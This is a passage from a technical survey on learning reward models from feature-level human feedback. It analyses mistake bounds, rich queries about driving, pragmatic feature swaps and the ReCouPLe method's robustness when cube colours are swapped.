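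2. The learner predicts a class and cites a similar animal that it has already seen. It classifies the seahorse as a mammal, like the horse.
3. If the prediction is right, the teacher gives no feedback.
4. If the prediction is wrong, the teacher supplies the correct class, fish, and a feature that separates the two animals: the seahorse lives in water.

Living in water only has to separate the seahorse's group, perhaps bony fish, from the horse's group, perhaps land mammals. It doesn't have to separate all fish from all mammals, and it can't, since whales live in water too. The theory assumes that the animals fall into $m$ such groups, which the learner doesn't know. It also assumes that all members of a group belong to the same class and that, for any two groups from different classes, some feature separates them.

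The learning algorithm keeps a list of rules and a default prediction. In a run on a dataset of 101 animals with 21 yes-or-no features, the first animal was a frog, so the default was "amphibian". Its next mistake was on a worm, which belongs to the class "other" and, unlike the frog, has no backbone. The algorithm added a rule that animals without a backbone are "other". Later it applied this rule to a termite, citing the worm. The correction was that a termite is an insect and has six legs, so the algorithm narrowed the rule to animals with neither a backbone nor six legs.

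The algorithm makes at most $m^2$ mistakes, however long it runs. Each mistake adds exactly one condition to the list, either by starting a rule or by narrowing one, so counting the conditions bounds the mistakes. There are at most $m$ rules, because a rule always covers the whole group of the animal that started it, so no other member of that group can start another. Each rule has at most $m$ conditions, because it starts with one and gains at most one for each of the other $m-1$ groups, since each new condition excludes an entire group.

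The limit is $m^2$ whether there are 21 features or infinitely many, because the learner uses only the features that the teacher names and doesn't search for one that works. If the teacher names only $k$ different features, the limit is $km$, which is lower when $k$ is smaller than $m$.

In the run that began with the frog, the algorithm made 14 mistakes before its rules classified all the animals correctly. It ended with eight rules, which implies at least eight groups, and the theoretical maximum for eight groups is 64 mistakes. A program supplied the corrections by choosing at random among the features that separated the two animals, whereas a person might choose more general features.

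These results concern class labels, so they apply to preferences only when the person gives a verdict on one item at a time. For example, a chef could teach a learner which mushrooms are acceptable by saying "no, unlike that one, this one is slimy." The theorem doesn't cover a reward with many levels or a choice between two acceptable mushrooms.

### When the teacher is wrong

Some animals don't fit simple rules, and teachers make mistakes. Giving every exception its own group can greatly raise the limit on mistakes. Dasgupta and Sabato (2020), in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*, construct a case in which a single group with exceptions turns into at least $d+1$ groups, where $d$ is the number of features, so the limit again depends on the number of features. With 100 features, it would be at least $101^2$, or 10,201 mistakes. They also prove that no algorithm can improve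 on the order of $m^2$ mistakes for $m$ groups with a perfect teacher, so a better algorithm can't make up for the extra groups.

Their own algorithm tolerates exceptions directly. It narrows a rule only after several mistakes have pointed to the same feature, and deletes rules that have grown too long or accumulated too many conflicting corrections. Sabato (2022), in *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback*, found that a simpler algorithm with a better guarantee could narrow rules immediately, as in the original, and delete any that reach $m$ conditions. With $r$ exceptions, it makes at most

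$$m(m-1) + mr$$

mistakes. For ten groups and five exceptions this is 140, compared with as many as 915 under the 2020 guarantee. Neither limit depends on the number of features.

Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025), in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, dropped the assumption about groups and asked what feature feedback can achieve in general. They give an example where its advantage over labels is as large as possible. Each case is an infinite list of yes-or-no features, and the label is always the value of the same feature. A learner with feature feedback can predict "no", citing a case in which all the features are "no", until it makes a mistake. The teacher then has to name the feature that determines the label, and the learner never makes another mistake. With labels alone, infinitely many features remain possible after any number of cases, and an opponent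 who picks the cases can force a mistake every time.

The advantage is far smaller when the list is finite. A learner that gets only labels can predict the label that most of the still-possible features imply, so every mistake rules out at least half of them. It makes at most six mistakes with 100 features and 19 with a million. Feature feedback still needs only one correction, but 19 are easy to give.

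Bar Oz and colleagues also found that wrong answers can do more damage with feature feedback than with labels. Let $b$ be the most mistakes the best algorithm could make with a perfect teacher. If the teacher gives wrong feedback in $r$ rounds, restarting that algorithm whenever it exceeds $b$ mistakes limits the total to $(r+1)b + r$. For some problems, no algorithm can guarantee fewer than $(r+1)b - r - 2$. With $b = 10$ and $r = 20$, these limits are 230 and 188. A learner that uses only labels and has the same $b$ makes about 20 mistakes plus some multiple of 24.

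Feature feedback is more sensitive to teacher errors because the learner has to cite past cases. If the teacher once gave a case the wrong label, every later feature that contrasts a new case with it may be useless. In the worst problems, the learner has to make $b$ mistakes before it can discover each such error. If the teacher is wrong in a fixed share of rounds, no general algorithm is guaranteed to bring its mistake rate down to the teacher's error rate. (With the group structure, Sabato's algorithm does get down to the exception rate, provided the cases are random draws from one fixed distribution.) But $b$ is often much smaller with feature feedback than with labels, as the infinite list shows, so the learner can still make fewer mistakes with feature feedback.

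### Labelled words in text classification

Researchers in text classification were using feature feedback more than a decade before these theorems. In *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances*, Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006) tested how much perfect advice about relevant words could help. They simulated this advice by using the labels of the whole collection to select the words. When a classifier had only seven labelled documents to learn to tell posts about cars from posts about motorcycles, restricting it to the selected words raised its F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) from 0.43 to 0.72. With 1,000 labelled documents, classifiers did better using every word. The advice made up for missing labelled data, as the sparse-learning bounds would suggest.

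Each feature answer also takes less time, because judging a word is quicker than reading a document. In *Learning from Labeled Features using Generalized Expectation Criteria* (2008), Druck, Mann and McCallum asked people to label words for one classifier and documents for another. On posts about IBM and Mac computers, one minute of labelling words gave 80% accuracy, while ten minutes of labelling documents gave 77%.

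The method also learns about words that nobody labelled. If an annotator marks "puck" as a sign of hockey, training makes the model predict hockey for most documents that contain it. Because training favours many small weights over a few large ones, the model also gives some weight to "goal", which often appears in the same documents. The annotator does not have to label "goal", but the model now relies on a correlation in its training documents and could misclassify articles about a baseball club's financial goals.

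### Which guarantees survive a distribution shift?

All these results assume that the learner can already measure the features. Yao and colleagues fix them in advance, and the animal classifier must be able to check whether any new animal lives in water. The results also require answers that are mostly right. Many of them, including Poulis and Dasgupta's theorem about new cases, assume that training and test cases come from the same distribution, so their guarantees don't apply if that distribution shifts.

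The error rates for comparisons are even weaker here, because they measure error on the pairs that people compared. In the box example, a learner that returned the weights (1, 2) when the true weights were (5, 0) would have zero error by this measure, even though it would fail the colour swap.

Yao and colleagues prove a stronger result that bounds the error in the weights themselves. This one still holds after a shift, because nearly correct weights give nearly correct scores for any pair whose features differ by a moderate amount. But it requires training pairs in which the features vary separately enough to be told apart, and the box comparisons don't meet that condition.

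A correct feature answer can supply information that the training pairs lack. If the annotator says that size matters and colour doesn't, the learner can drop colour. Every training pair then differs by one unit of size, and so does the pair with swapped colours, so any guarantee about the score difference on the training pairs also holds for the swapped pair. Besides reducing the number of comparisons needed, the answer makes the result robust to shifts, but only in features that the learner has dropped. If two features that both matter always occur together in training, naming them does not let the learner work out their separate weights.

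Favouring the named feature may not be enough. Suppose the learner divides the penalty on the size weight by $c$, as Poulis and Dasgupta do, and picks the lowest-penalty weights that give a score difference of 5 on the training pairs. With $c$ = 1, the weights are (1, 2), and the learner still scores the small red box higher than the large blue one. With $c$ = 4, the two boxes tie. With $c$ = 10, the weights are about (3.6, 0.7), and the large box has a 90% chance of being preferred.

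The mistake limits for discriminative feature feedback, apart from those for random draws, hold for cases in any order. A learner could see only land animals for a year and then only sea creatures, and its total number of mistakes would still be at most $m^2$. The limit holds because the groups cover all the animals that will ever arrive, and each correction separates whole groups, including members the learner hasn't seen. The learner might make most of its mistakes just after the change, however, and the limit holds only if the teacher is still there to correct them. Mistake limits for learning from labels alone can also hold after such a change, such as the limit of six for a label that depends on one of 100 features. Feature feedback can reduce how many corrections the learner needs, but both kinds of limit depend on continued correction, so neither protects a reward model that its designers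 freeze after training.

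## How does a learner use an answer about which feature mattered?

A learner usually can't safely drop the features a person didn't mention. A passenger who says speed was the problem may be mistaken, or may have left out something that mattered slightly less. A training method therefore needs a rule for turning such a remark into a change in the reward. Researchers have treated the answer as noisy evidence about the reward weights, used it to generate new comparisons, and trained the reward model to predict it.

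### Evidence about the weights

Basu and colleagues call a choice between two trajectories, together with their question about the most responsible feature, a "rich query". In their model, the probability that a person names feature $f$ is

$$P(f \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\beta\,|\theta_f \Delta_f|}}{\sum_i e^{\beta\,|\theta_i \Delta_i|}}$$

where $\Delta_f$ is the gap between the trajectories on that feature, $\theta_f$ is its weight, and $\beta$ measures how reliably people spot the largest contribution. When $\beta$ is zero, they name features at random. (One version of the formula in the paper uses the weight with its sign, which would make people very unlikely to name a feature they want less of.)

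The learner keeps a belief, meaning a probability for every candidate set of weights. After each answer it multiplies each probability by the chance that those weights would have produced that answer, then rescales the results to add up to one. This is Bayes' rule. Here is how it works for the four sets of weights that explained the choice of a large red box over a small blue one equally well, with $\beta = 1$:

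| Weights (size, colour) | Belief at the start | After the choice of the large red box | After the answer "size" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 25% | 25% | 56% |
| (3, 1) | 25% | 25% | 41% |
| (1, 2) | 25% | 25% | 2.7% |
| (0, 2.5) | 25% | 25% | 0.4% |

The annotator's choice alone doesn't help the learner distinguish between the four candidates, because all four gave it the same probability. The answer about which feature mattered nearly rules out the two candidates that rely mostly on colour. This raises the learner's estimated probability that the annotator would pick a large blue box over a small red one from 44% to 86%.

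In this two-feature case, the answer "size" gives the learner exactly as much information as a choice of the large box in a colour-swapped pair, because the probability of each depends on the contribution of size minus the contribution of colour. The learner therefore gets the information from the decisive comparison without anyone building the pair.

The learner also still assigns a 41% probability to the weights (3, 1), under which colour matters. This is reasonable because size would then contribute 3 and colour 2, so an annotator with those weights would truthfully name size.

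### Choosing the pair, and "I don't know"

A feature question is useful only if the two trajectories being compared differ in the right ways. Basu and colleagues prepared 7,000 pairs of trajectories from 19 plausible reward functions and 40 road situations. Every trajectory was the best possible under some reward function, so people were in effect comparing driving styles. After each answer, the program picked the pair with the greatest expected "volume removed", which is the amount of belief the next answer would remove before rescaling.

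Some feature questions have no good answer because several features contributed about equally. Simulated users could therefore say "I don't know", in which case the learner used only the choice. For one set of true weights, after 40 queries, allowing this answer raised the probability the learner assigned to those weights from 0.012 to 0.016, and the probability it assigned to all weights close to them from 0.6 to 0.8.

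Basu and colleagues then gave the program a model of when people would skip a question, so that it could avoid wasting questions. The two figures fell to 0.003 and 0.23, about as bad as asking no feature questions. They suspected that the rule for selecting pairs had caused the drop.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that this rule has a serious flaw. With two options, the expected volume removed can never exceed 1/2, and two identical trajectories reach that maximum. The person's answer is then a coin toss under any weights, so the learner can't predict it, but it also can't learn from it. Their replacement, information gain, subtracts the person's uncertainty from the learner's:

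$$I = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(\text{answer} \mid \theta)\big]$$

$H$ is uncertainty in bits. For identical trajectories, the gain is 1 − 1 = 0. If half the candidate weights firmly predict one choice and half firmly predict the other, the gain is 1 − 0 = 1. Volume removal scores both pairs the same. People in the user studies by Bıyık and colleagues also found the questions chosen by information gain easier to answer.

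The same flaw affects rich queries. Seven features give 14 possible combinations of choice and feature, and a pair of identical trajectories gets the maximum score of 13/14. Modelling skips lowers the score of pairs that people would certainly skip, but pairs just past the threshold, where the feature answer is still close to random, score almost as high as before. This may be why modelling skips backfired, though neither team tested this explanation.

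### Results for driving styles

The main simulation used 20 sets of true weights over the seven driving features, with up to 40 queries per set. When the simulated users answered perfectly, rich queries beat plain comparisons on all four measures. The evidence of improvement was very strong for the learner's belief in the true weights, but much weaker for the similarity between its best guess and those weights (p = 0.02). Feature answers may therefore have increased the learner's confidence more than they improved its best guess.

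One measure was regret, the true reward lost when a car optimises the learned reward in a set of test environments. Regret is a harder test than reward accuracy because it includes the optimisation step, where Tien and colleagues' simulated robots went wrong. Regret was significantly lower with rich queries.

Basu and colleagues also used a small pilot study to estimate how often people make mistakes. They were surprised to find that people chose between trajectories much more reliably when a feature question followed. For a pair whose true rewards differ by one unit, the fitted values imply that people choose correctly 83% of the time with comparisons alone and 99.6% of the time when a feature question follows. This is probably because, to make the feature answers more useful, the program selected pairs that differed on only a few features, and such pairs are also easier to compare.

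Some of the advantage may therefore come from better pairs. Another simulation made every comparison perfect and varied only the quality of the feature answers, which avoided part of this problem. Performance ranged from that of plain comparisons, when users named features at random, to that of perfect users.

In the study with real people, ten students answered 20 queries of each type, and the program learned two reward functions for each student. The students then watched both resulting cars in ten test environments and preferred the one trained with rich queries 74% of the time. They also rated its driving as closer to what they wanted.

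But 20 rich queries yield 40 answers, and the study did not test whether 20 extra comparisons would have closed the gap. The result mainly concerns sample efficiency per query. The learned reward also worked when a car acted on it in the test environments, but the researchers did not choose those environments to break correlations between features.

### Turning silence into data

Peng and colleagues put feature answers into the training penalty directly. Their penalty has two parts:

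$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{examples}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{features}}$$

The first part is the usual Bradley-Terry penalty on the choice between two mushrooms. The second applies the same formula to one feature at a time, so if the chef prefers A's colour to B's, training raises the reward for A's colour above the reward for B's. The setting $\alpha = 0.5$ worked best.

The feature part changes the small reward for each feature value, but not the weight that multiplies it. A chef may prefer green to red and heavy to light, but these answers don't show which preference counts for more. The researchers therefore also ask people to describe which features mattered in the choice, and infer that every unmentioned feature was irrelevant. They call this inference "pragmatic" because it relies on cooperative speakers mentioning what matters and leaving out the rest.

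The learner uses the inference to make new training pairs:

1. A person compares mushroom ⟨0, 1⟩ with mushroom ⟨10, 2⟩, where the first number might be poison content.
2. The person prefers ⟨0, 1⟩ and says that the first feature was the reason.
3. The learner swaps the values of the second feature, which gives ⟨0, 2⟩ and ⟨10, 1⟩.
4. It records that the person prefers ⟨0, 2⟩, without asking.

If $m$ unmentioned features differ between the two mushrooms, the learner can swap any combination of them, which gives $2^m - 1$ new pairs. When each mushroom has six features, a single answer yields up to 31 extra pairs if it names one feature and up to seven if it names three.

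Suppose the annotator picks the large red box over the small blue one and mentions only size. The learner then adds a pair in which a large blue box beats a small red one. The difference in (size, colour) is (1, 2) for the original pair and (1, −2) for the new one. If both weights start at zero, the two pairs push the colour weight equally hard in opposite directions, so it stays at zero while the size weight grows.

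The swap also corrects a model that has already learned the wrong weights. If the weights start at (1, 2) and each step uses both pairs with a step size of 0.1, the model scores the large blue box above the small red one after eight steps. The colour weight then keeps shrinking towards zero. Designers use hand-built pairs against shortcuts in the same way, but here the annotator's remark identifies which feature to vary.

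### When silence is misleading

People also leave out features that matter a little. Suppose the annotator's true weights are (5, 0.5), so that size contributes 5 to the choice and colour contributes 1. The annotator names size, and the swapped pair has the correct label, since the large blue box still scores 4 higher. But training on both pairs drives the colour weight to zero. The model will then score a red box and a blue box of the same size equally, although this annotator would pick the red one 73% of the time.

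With more features, the new labels can be wrong, because several smaller reasons can together outweigh the one the annotator named. Suppose size contributes 2 to a choice, while colour and handle shape contribute 1.5 each. An annotator who names only the main reason says "size". If the learner then swaps the other two features, the large box loses by 1, but the learner records it as the winner.

The wording of the question therefore matters. Basu and colleagues ask for the single most responsible feature, and their formula allows for others that contributed less. Peng and colleagues ask for all the important features, so the learner can infer more from a feature that is left out, but the person must give a complete answer. Raghavan and colleagues were more cautious with text. They expected people to overlook some useful words, so they multiplied the values of words marked as relevant by ten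 and left the others unchanged.

A feature that is irrelevant to one choice may still matter to others. Peng and colleagues describe two versions of the swap. The first assumes that the feature never matters and fills in every possible value, so the learner would also make pairs with green and black boxes. The second, which they chose as safer, assumes only that the feature didn't matter in this context and for these values, so the learner only exchanges red and blue.

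How much safer it is to exchange red and blue depends on the reward model. If colour is a single number with one weight, the exchange brings that weight to zero, so green will not affect the reward either. If every colour has a separate reward, the exchange only makes the rewards for red and blue equal and leaves open how the annotator views green.

### Mushrooms and flights

In the mushroom task of Peng and colleagues, each mushroom had six features with three possible values each. One, three or all six features affected the reward, depending on the condition. A program with access to the true reward answered the questions, and the researchers measured the probability that the learned model assigned to the mushroom with the highest true reward.

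Models trained on choices alone did worst. Feature comparisons and swaps each helped, and the combination needed the fewest pairs to reach an accurate reward. The advantage was largest when only one feature mattered, as the count of extra pairs would predict. (By the same count, the swap should add nothing when all six features matter and the user names all of them, but the researchers report that it helped there too.)

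The second task used real people's written descriptions of their flight preferences, such as "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". GPT-4, a language model, converted each description into a list of ones and zeros showing which of eight features, including price, airline and arrival time, mattered. Across 20 reward functions, the combined method again learned faster than the one that used choices alone, even though the descriptions were messy.

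In a third experiment, 36 people each answered 30 questions about mushrooms. Twelve gave only choices, twelve also compared features, and twelve also compared features and gave a description. The results resembled those of the simulation. However, participants answered according to reward functions the researchers had given them and taught them to read. The experiment shows that people can report a known rule accurately enough to train a model, which is easier than working out what they themselves value.

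All three experiments measure sample efficiency within one task. The researchers sampled the mushroom pairs at random, so there was no misleading correlation for the feature answers to correct. The swap should help when such a correlation exists, as the boxes illustrate, but these experiments don't test that. Hwang and colleagues later adapted the method as a baseline in experiments that do.

The comparison is also per pair of mushrooms rather than per answer. Someone who answers a question about every feature gives seven answers per pair, while someone who only chooses gives one.

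### Predicting the reason

*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model to predict annotators' reasons as well as their preferences. Annotators compared clips of a simulated off-road vehicle driving around obstacles to a goal, picked one, and ticked one or more reasons, such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness". The dataset contains 350 such answers, with 90% used for training and the rest for validation.

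The reward model is a small neural network with one hidden layer and two outputs. One output is the reward, and the other gives a probability for each reason tag on the preferred clip. The training penalty is

$$L = L_{\text{preference}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{reason}} + 0.001\,L_{\text{regularisation}}$$

The last term penalises large rewards and jumps in reward from one moment to the next, and needs no human input. After training, the vehicle learns from the usual task reward plus a small multiple of the learned human reward, and doesn't use the reason output.

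The tags can therefore affect the reward only through the hidden layer that the two outputs share. To predict "safe clearance", the network has to represent something related to clearance, which makes that information easier for the reward to use, but training doesn't require the reward to depend on it.

In the box example, this method could fail completely. If the annotator ticks "size" every time, the network can predict the tag perfectly by always outputting "size", regardless of the boxes, and the colour weight would not change. The swap works here because it changes the training pairs.

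Adding the human reward to the task reward raised the vehicle's success rate from 67.5% to 77.5% across four held-out scenes. That comparison doesn't show whether the reasons helped, because the task-only vehicle had learned from no human feedback of any kind. A second experiment separated the parts. The researchers trained reward models with and without reasons and regularisation, and used each at two strengths:

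| Penalty used to train the reward model | Success, strength 0.1 | Annotators' approval, strength 0.1 | Success, strength 0.2 | Annotators' approval, strength 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 66.7% | 33.1% | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Preferences and reasons | 73.3% | 65.4% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Preferences and regularisation | 75.0% | 68.3% | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| All three | 78.3% | 67.2% | 73.3% | 80.0% |

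Approval is how often three annotators preferred the vehicle's route without knowing which method had produced it. Adding reasons to preferences alone roughly doubled or tripled approval, but adding regularisation instead did at least as well in every column. Once regularisation was in place, adding reasons slightly lowered approval. It also raised success by about three percentage points at one strength, lowered it by about eight at the other, and kept the vehicle a little further from obstacles.

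These differences suggest that much of the apparent benefit of reasons came from making the reward smoother or less extreme, which the designer can do without asking anyone. Nayak and colleagues themselves describe preferences with regularisation as a strong alternative to the full method. But the differences are too small, and come from too few scenes, to show that reasons are useless.

The held-out scenes partly test transfer, because the vehicle had to handle new layouts. But the task and the kinds of obstacle stayed the same, and the researchers did not reverse any correlation from the training clips.

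### How much work is a feature question?

Whether feature answers are worth collecting depends on what else the person could do in the same time. With documents, the comparison favours features, because participants in the study by Raghavan and colleagues took an average of 2.8 seconds to judge a word and 14.3 seconds to label a document. However, they rated words as slightly less easy than documents (3.8 against 4.2, on a scale where 5 is very easy).

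They were also far from perfect. People found 65% of the 20 most useful words for each topic, and 58% of the words they marked were on that list. One participant decided that "ct" was not a sign of articles about company earnings, and realised that it meant "cents" only after reading some documents. But a participant who often confused earnings reports with acquisitions still picked out useful words for the topic.

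For robots the difference in time is smaller. In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012), 18 people taught a humanoid robot to pour and to add salt. The robot asked scripted questions about features ("Can I pour at different heights?") and about whole movements ("Can I pour cereal like this?"). People took 7.2 seconds to answer the feature questions and 3.3 seconds to answer the movement questions. Excluding cases where someone had trouble understanding the robot, the feature questions took 4.1 seconds. The robot needed longer to act out a whole movement than to ask about a feature, so the total times were almost equal.

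Thirteen of the 18 participants thought the feature questions were the smartest, but only five thought they were the easiest to answer, while ten chose questions about whole movements. One participant said that the question about pouring heights had no yes-or-no answer because "it depended". A system that accepts only yes or no would lose the information needed to distinguish a feature that is irrelevant in one situation from one that is irrelevant in all situations.

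In the mushroom study, people who compared every feature took longer than those who only made choices, found it harder to describe their preferences and were more frustrated. The group that also wrote descriptions showed no significant increase in time, difficulty or frustration. Peng and colleagues conclude that descriptions feel more natural than a full list of feature questions. But the people who wrote descriptions also answered all the same feature questions, so it is odd that they didn't take significantly longer. With 12 people in each group, the tests could easily have missed a real difference.

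A learner can also reduce the work by telling people which feature to look at. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses demonstrations to sort features into those the person taught well, those that remain unclear and those that are irrelevant. The robot keeps its belief about the well-taught features, resets its belief about the unclear ones and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then asks the person to compare trajectories, focusing on the unclear features. This makes an ordinary choice between instances much more like a feature comparison.

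Twelve people tried the system on a simulated arm that carried a mug of coffee past a person and a laptop. After ten comparisons for each task, both the revised starting belief and the request to focus improved the learned reward, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects. The request also made the questions easier and reduced the reported workload. The researchers supplied the correct sorting of features, so the study doesn't show what would happen if the robot directed people to the wrong feature.

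In simulations where only one feature was unclear, comparisons focused on that feature improved the learned reward quickly at first, but the reward then got worse as more answers came in. For example, the robot could learn from the answers to stay away from the person, but not how to trade that off against keeping clear of the laptop. One participant in the study had the same difficulty, and wasn't "sure how much to prioritize [the feature] over the other factors". Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the unclear features become settled, but they have not yet tested when to do it.

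## Does feature-level feedback hold up when the situation changes?

Hwang and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a stated reason stops a reward model from learning a shortcut. A simulated robot arm had to handle the larger of two cubes, and the researchers swapped the cubes' colours after training.

### Splitting the reward along the stated reason

Their method, ReCouPLe, uses a language model to turn text into vectors (lists of numbers). The task description, such as "pick up larger cube to target sphere", becomes a vector $\theta$, and the reason, "the cube is larger", becomes a vector $\psi$. A second network, the encoder, turns a trajectory $\tau$ into a vector $\varphi(\tau)$. Only the encoder changes during training. The reward is

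$$r(\tau) = \varphi(\tau) \cdot \theta$$

This is a weighted sum of features again, but the weights come from the wording of the task and the encoder learns the features.

ReCouPLe then splits the trajectory's vector into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder at right angles to it:

$$\varphi_{\parallel} = \frac{\varphi \cdot \psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \varphi_{\perp} = \varphi - \varphi_{\parallel}$$

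The reward splits in the same way, into $r_{\parallel} = \varphi_{\parallel} \cdot \theta$ and $r_{\perp} = \varphi_{\perp} \cdot \theta$.

The first training penalty, the reason loss, is the usual Bradley-Terry penalty computed from $r_{\parallel}$ alone. The part of the reward that matches the reason therefore has to predict the person's choice without help from anything else. A second penalty limits what the remainder can do, and it comes in two versions. ReCouPLe-EC uses an equality loss, which pushes the two trajectories towards the same remainder:

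$$L_{\text{eq}} = \big(r_{\perp}(A) - r_{\perp}(B)\big)^2$$

ReCouPLe-IC uses an inequality loss. If $\Delta_{\parallel}$ and $\Delta_{\perp}$ are the preferred trajectory's leads on the two parts of the reward, the loss is

$$L_{\text{ineq}} = -\log \frac{e^{\Delta_{\parallel}}}{e^{\Delta_{\parallel}} + e^{\Delta_{\perp}}}$$

plus an ordinary Bradley-Terry penalty on the whole reward. This version only requires the reason to count for more than the rest.

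Suppose the preferred trajectory leads by 1 on the part that matches the reason and by 4 on the remainder, which mostly reflects colour. The total lead is 5, as with the weights (1, 2) in the box example, so ordinary training has almost nothing left to correct, although the model would choose wrongly after a colour swap. ReCouPLe's penalties are still large. The reason loss is 0.31, the equality loss is 16, and the first term of the inequality loss is 3.05. If training changed the leads to 5 on the matching part and 1 on the remainder, that term would drop to 0.02, but colour would still contribute a little and the equality loss would still be 1.

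ReCouPLe-EC thus treats the stated reason as the whole explanation of the choice, much as Peng and colleagues do when they infer that unmentioned features are irrelevant. ReCouPLe-IC treats it as the main explanation, which is closer to the question that Basu and colleagues asked about driving. (Both versions also include a small penalty that stops the part matching the reason from taking over the entire reward.)

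### Swapping the colours

The researchers trained one robot to handle the larger cube and another to handle the smaller one. They cut the robots' movements into clips and made 1,000 pairs for each task. The clip with the larger cube always won, and the reason given was always that the cube was larger. Within each task, size and colour were perfectly correlated. The larger cube was red when the robot had to pick up or pull a cube, and blue when it had to place or push one.

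The table shows reward accuracy on the Pick task. Every reward model except the first learned a second task at the same time. This was Place when the models received scene measurements, including each cube's size and colour, and Push when they received camera images.

| Training method | Familiar colours, measurements | Swapped colours, measurements | Swapped colours, images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, one task | 98.0% | 54.0% | 16.7% |
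| Comparisons, two tasks | 95.3% | 60.0% | 16.7% |
| Comparisons and a simple reason loss | 94.0% | 62.0% | 29.0% |
| ReCouPLe-IC | 96.7% | 63.3% | 43.3% |
| ReCouPLe-EC | 99.3% | 82.0% | 70.7% |

All five methods did well with familiar colours. With images and swapped colours, the models trained on comparisons were wrong five times out of six, as expected if they had learned to rely on the colour red.

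The simple reason loss adapts Peng and colleagues' feature comparisons. It trains the encoder to rank the preferred trajectory higher in the direction of the reason, but the reward can still use every other direction. With measurements, this raised accuracy after the swap by only two percentage points, even though the model had a reason for every pair. The adaptation leaves out Peng and colleagues' swapping of unmentioned features, which might have worked well here because the measurements listed each cube's colour.

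Removing ReCouPLe's second penalty, the equality loss, had a similar effect. Across Pick and Place with swapped colours, ReCouPLe averaged 87.2% with this loss and 72.6% without it, while comparisons alone averaged 71.0%. In this experiment, reasons therefore added little robustness unless the penalty stopped other features from explaining the preference. The words alone didn't help much either, since every model's task description already included "larger cube".

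### Why one reason needs several tasks

Nothing in these penalties tells the encoder that the direction of the reason stands for size. If the larger cube had been red in every task, the encoder could have put redness in that direction, and the penalties could still have fallen almost to zero. ReCouPLe works against this by using the same reason in tasks where the colours differ. Written out in full, the part of the reward that matches the reason is

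$$r_{\parallel} = \frac{(\varphi \cdot \psi)\,(\psi \cdot \theta)}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}$$

The task description affects this only through the single number $\psi \cdot \theta$. If that number is positive for both Pick and Place, whatever the encoder puts in the direction of the reason has to favour the right clip in both tasks. Redness would favour the wrong clip in Place. A model trained on comparisons alone can reward red in one task and blue in the other, because each task description supplies its own set of weights. ReCouPLe's encoder could still detect the task from the arm's movements and adjust for colour, which may be one reason why its accuracy is below 100%.

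The method therefore seems to need both reasons and variation between tasks, and Hwang and colleagues report no version of ReCouPLe trained on a single task. With measurements and four tasks, plain comparisons averaged about 86% after the swap and ReCouPLe-EC about 88%, so the extra tasks provided much of the benefit without any reasons. On Pull, ReCouPLe-EC scored 86.0%, below both plain comparisons (90.7%) and the simple reason loss (91.3%). But the simple reason loss oddly scored only 70.0% on Pull with the familiar colours, which suggests that the Pull figures are noisy.

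Reasons mattered much more with images. Across the four tasks, plain comparisons averaged 70.5% after the swap, the simple reason loss 88.9% and each version of ReCouPLe 98.5%. So a simple reason loss can help considerably in some conditions. (The image clips lasted 64 steps and the others only four, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.)

In another experiment, the background colour indicated which clip was preferred. In the puck-pushing task, good attempts had a blue background and bad ones a grey background. The colours were reversed in the task of pushing a puck past a wall. The annotations used four reasons for the first task and five for the second. After the researchers swapped the backgrounds, comparisons on both tasks gave 36.7% and 22.7% accuracy, ReCouPLe-EC gave 71.3% and 76.0%, and ReCouPLe-IC gave 79.3% and 90.0%. ReCouPLe-IC, the looser version, probably did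 better here because several things distinguished a good push from a bad one, and ReCouPLe-EC's equality loss penalises all the differences the annotator didn't mention.

### How many reasons are enough?

ReCouPLe-EC doesn't need a reason for every pair to hold up after the colour swap. Its accuracy on Pick was 82.0% when every pair had a reason, 76.7% when half did and 78.3% when a quarter did, so the exact proportion seems to matter little. The wording of the reasons can also vary. With 16 paraphrases, including "cube is bigger" and "smaller cube is not picked", accuracy on Pick rose to 86.7%.

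On Pick, ReCouPLe-EC, which adds reasons to comparisons, reached 73.3% with 200 pairs per task, while comparisons alone reached 69.3% with 2,000. Adding pairs also helped ReCouPLe-EC more than it helped comparisons alone, bringing it to 91.3% at 2,000. The advantage was smaller on Place, where ReCouPLe-EC scored 74.7% with 200 pairs and comparisons alone scored 76.7% with 2,000.

These extra comparisons all came from the same distribution, where each task had its own fixed colours. The experiments didn't test replacing the reasons with a few colour-swapped pairs, or with ties like those of Moya and colleagues. A test with equal annotation time might favour either approach.

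Hwang and colleagues also simulated all the tasks and generated all the preferences and reasons with programs. For the cubes, the reason was always correct, whereas a real annotator might say "it looked smoother", name the colour by mistake or give no useful reason. The researchers acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or costly to collect.

### Transfer to an unseen task

Hwang and colleagues tested transfer on four tasks, in which the arm pushed or picked up a puck with or without a wall in the way. They trained on three of them, with 2,000 preference pairs each, and held out picking up the puck without a wall. A simulated annotator gave the reason for each preference by drawing at random from the components of the true reward, such as grip or progress towards the goal. Components that had contributed more to the preferred clip's lead were more likely to be drawn, so the annotator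 sometimes gave a secondary reason, as people do.

Reward accuracy on the unseen task was 54.7% with comparisons alone, 55.3% with the simple reason loss, 62.7% with ReCouPLe-IC and 66.3% with ReCouPLe-EC. Again, adding reasons improved accuracy very little without a rule for the remainder.

The best of these figures is only 16 points above chance. One obstacle is that none of the models did well on the closest training task, picking up the puck with a wall in the way. Comparisons alone scored 57.7% on it and ReCouPLe-EC 65.0%, so there was little knowledge to transfer. The test set also had only 100 pairs for each task, so an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about five points. The researchers averaged over three training runs, but this doesn't remove that uncertainty.

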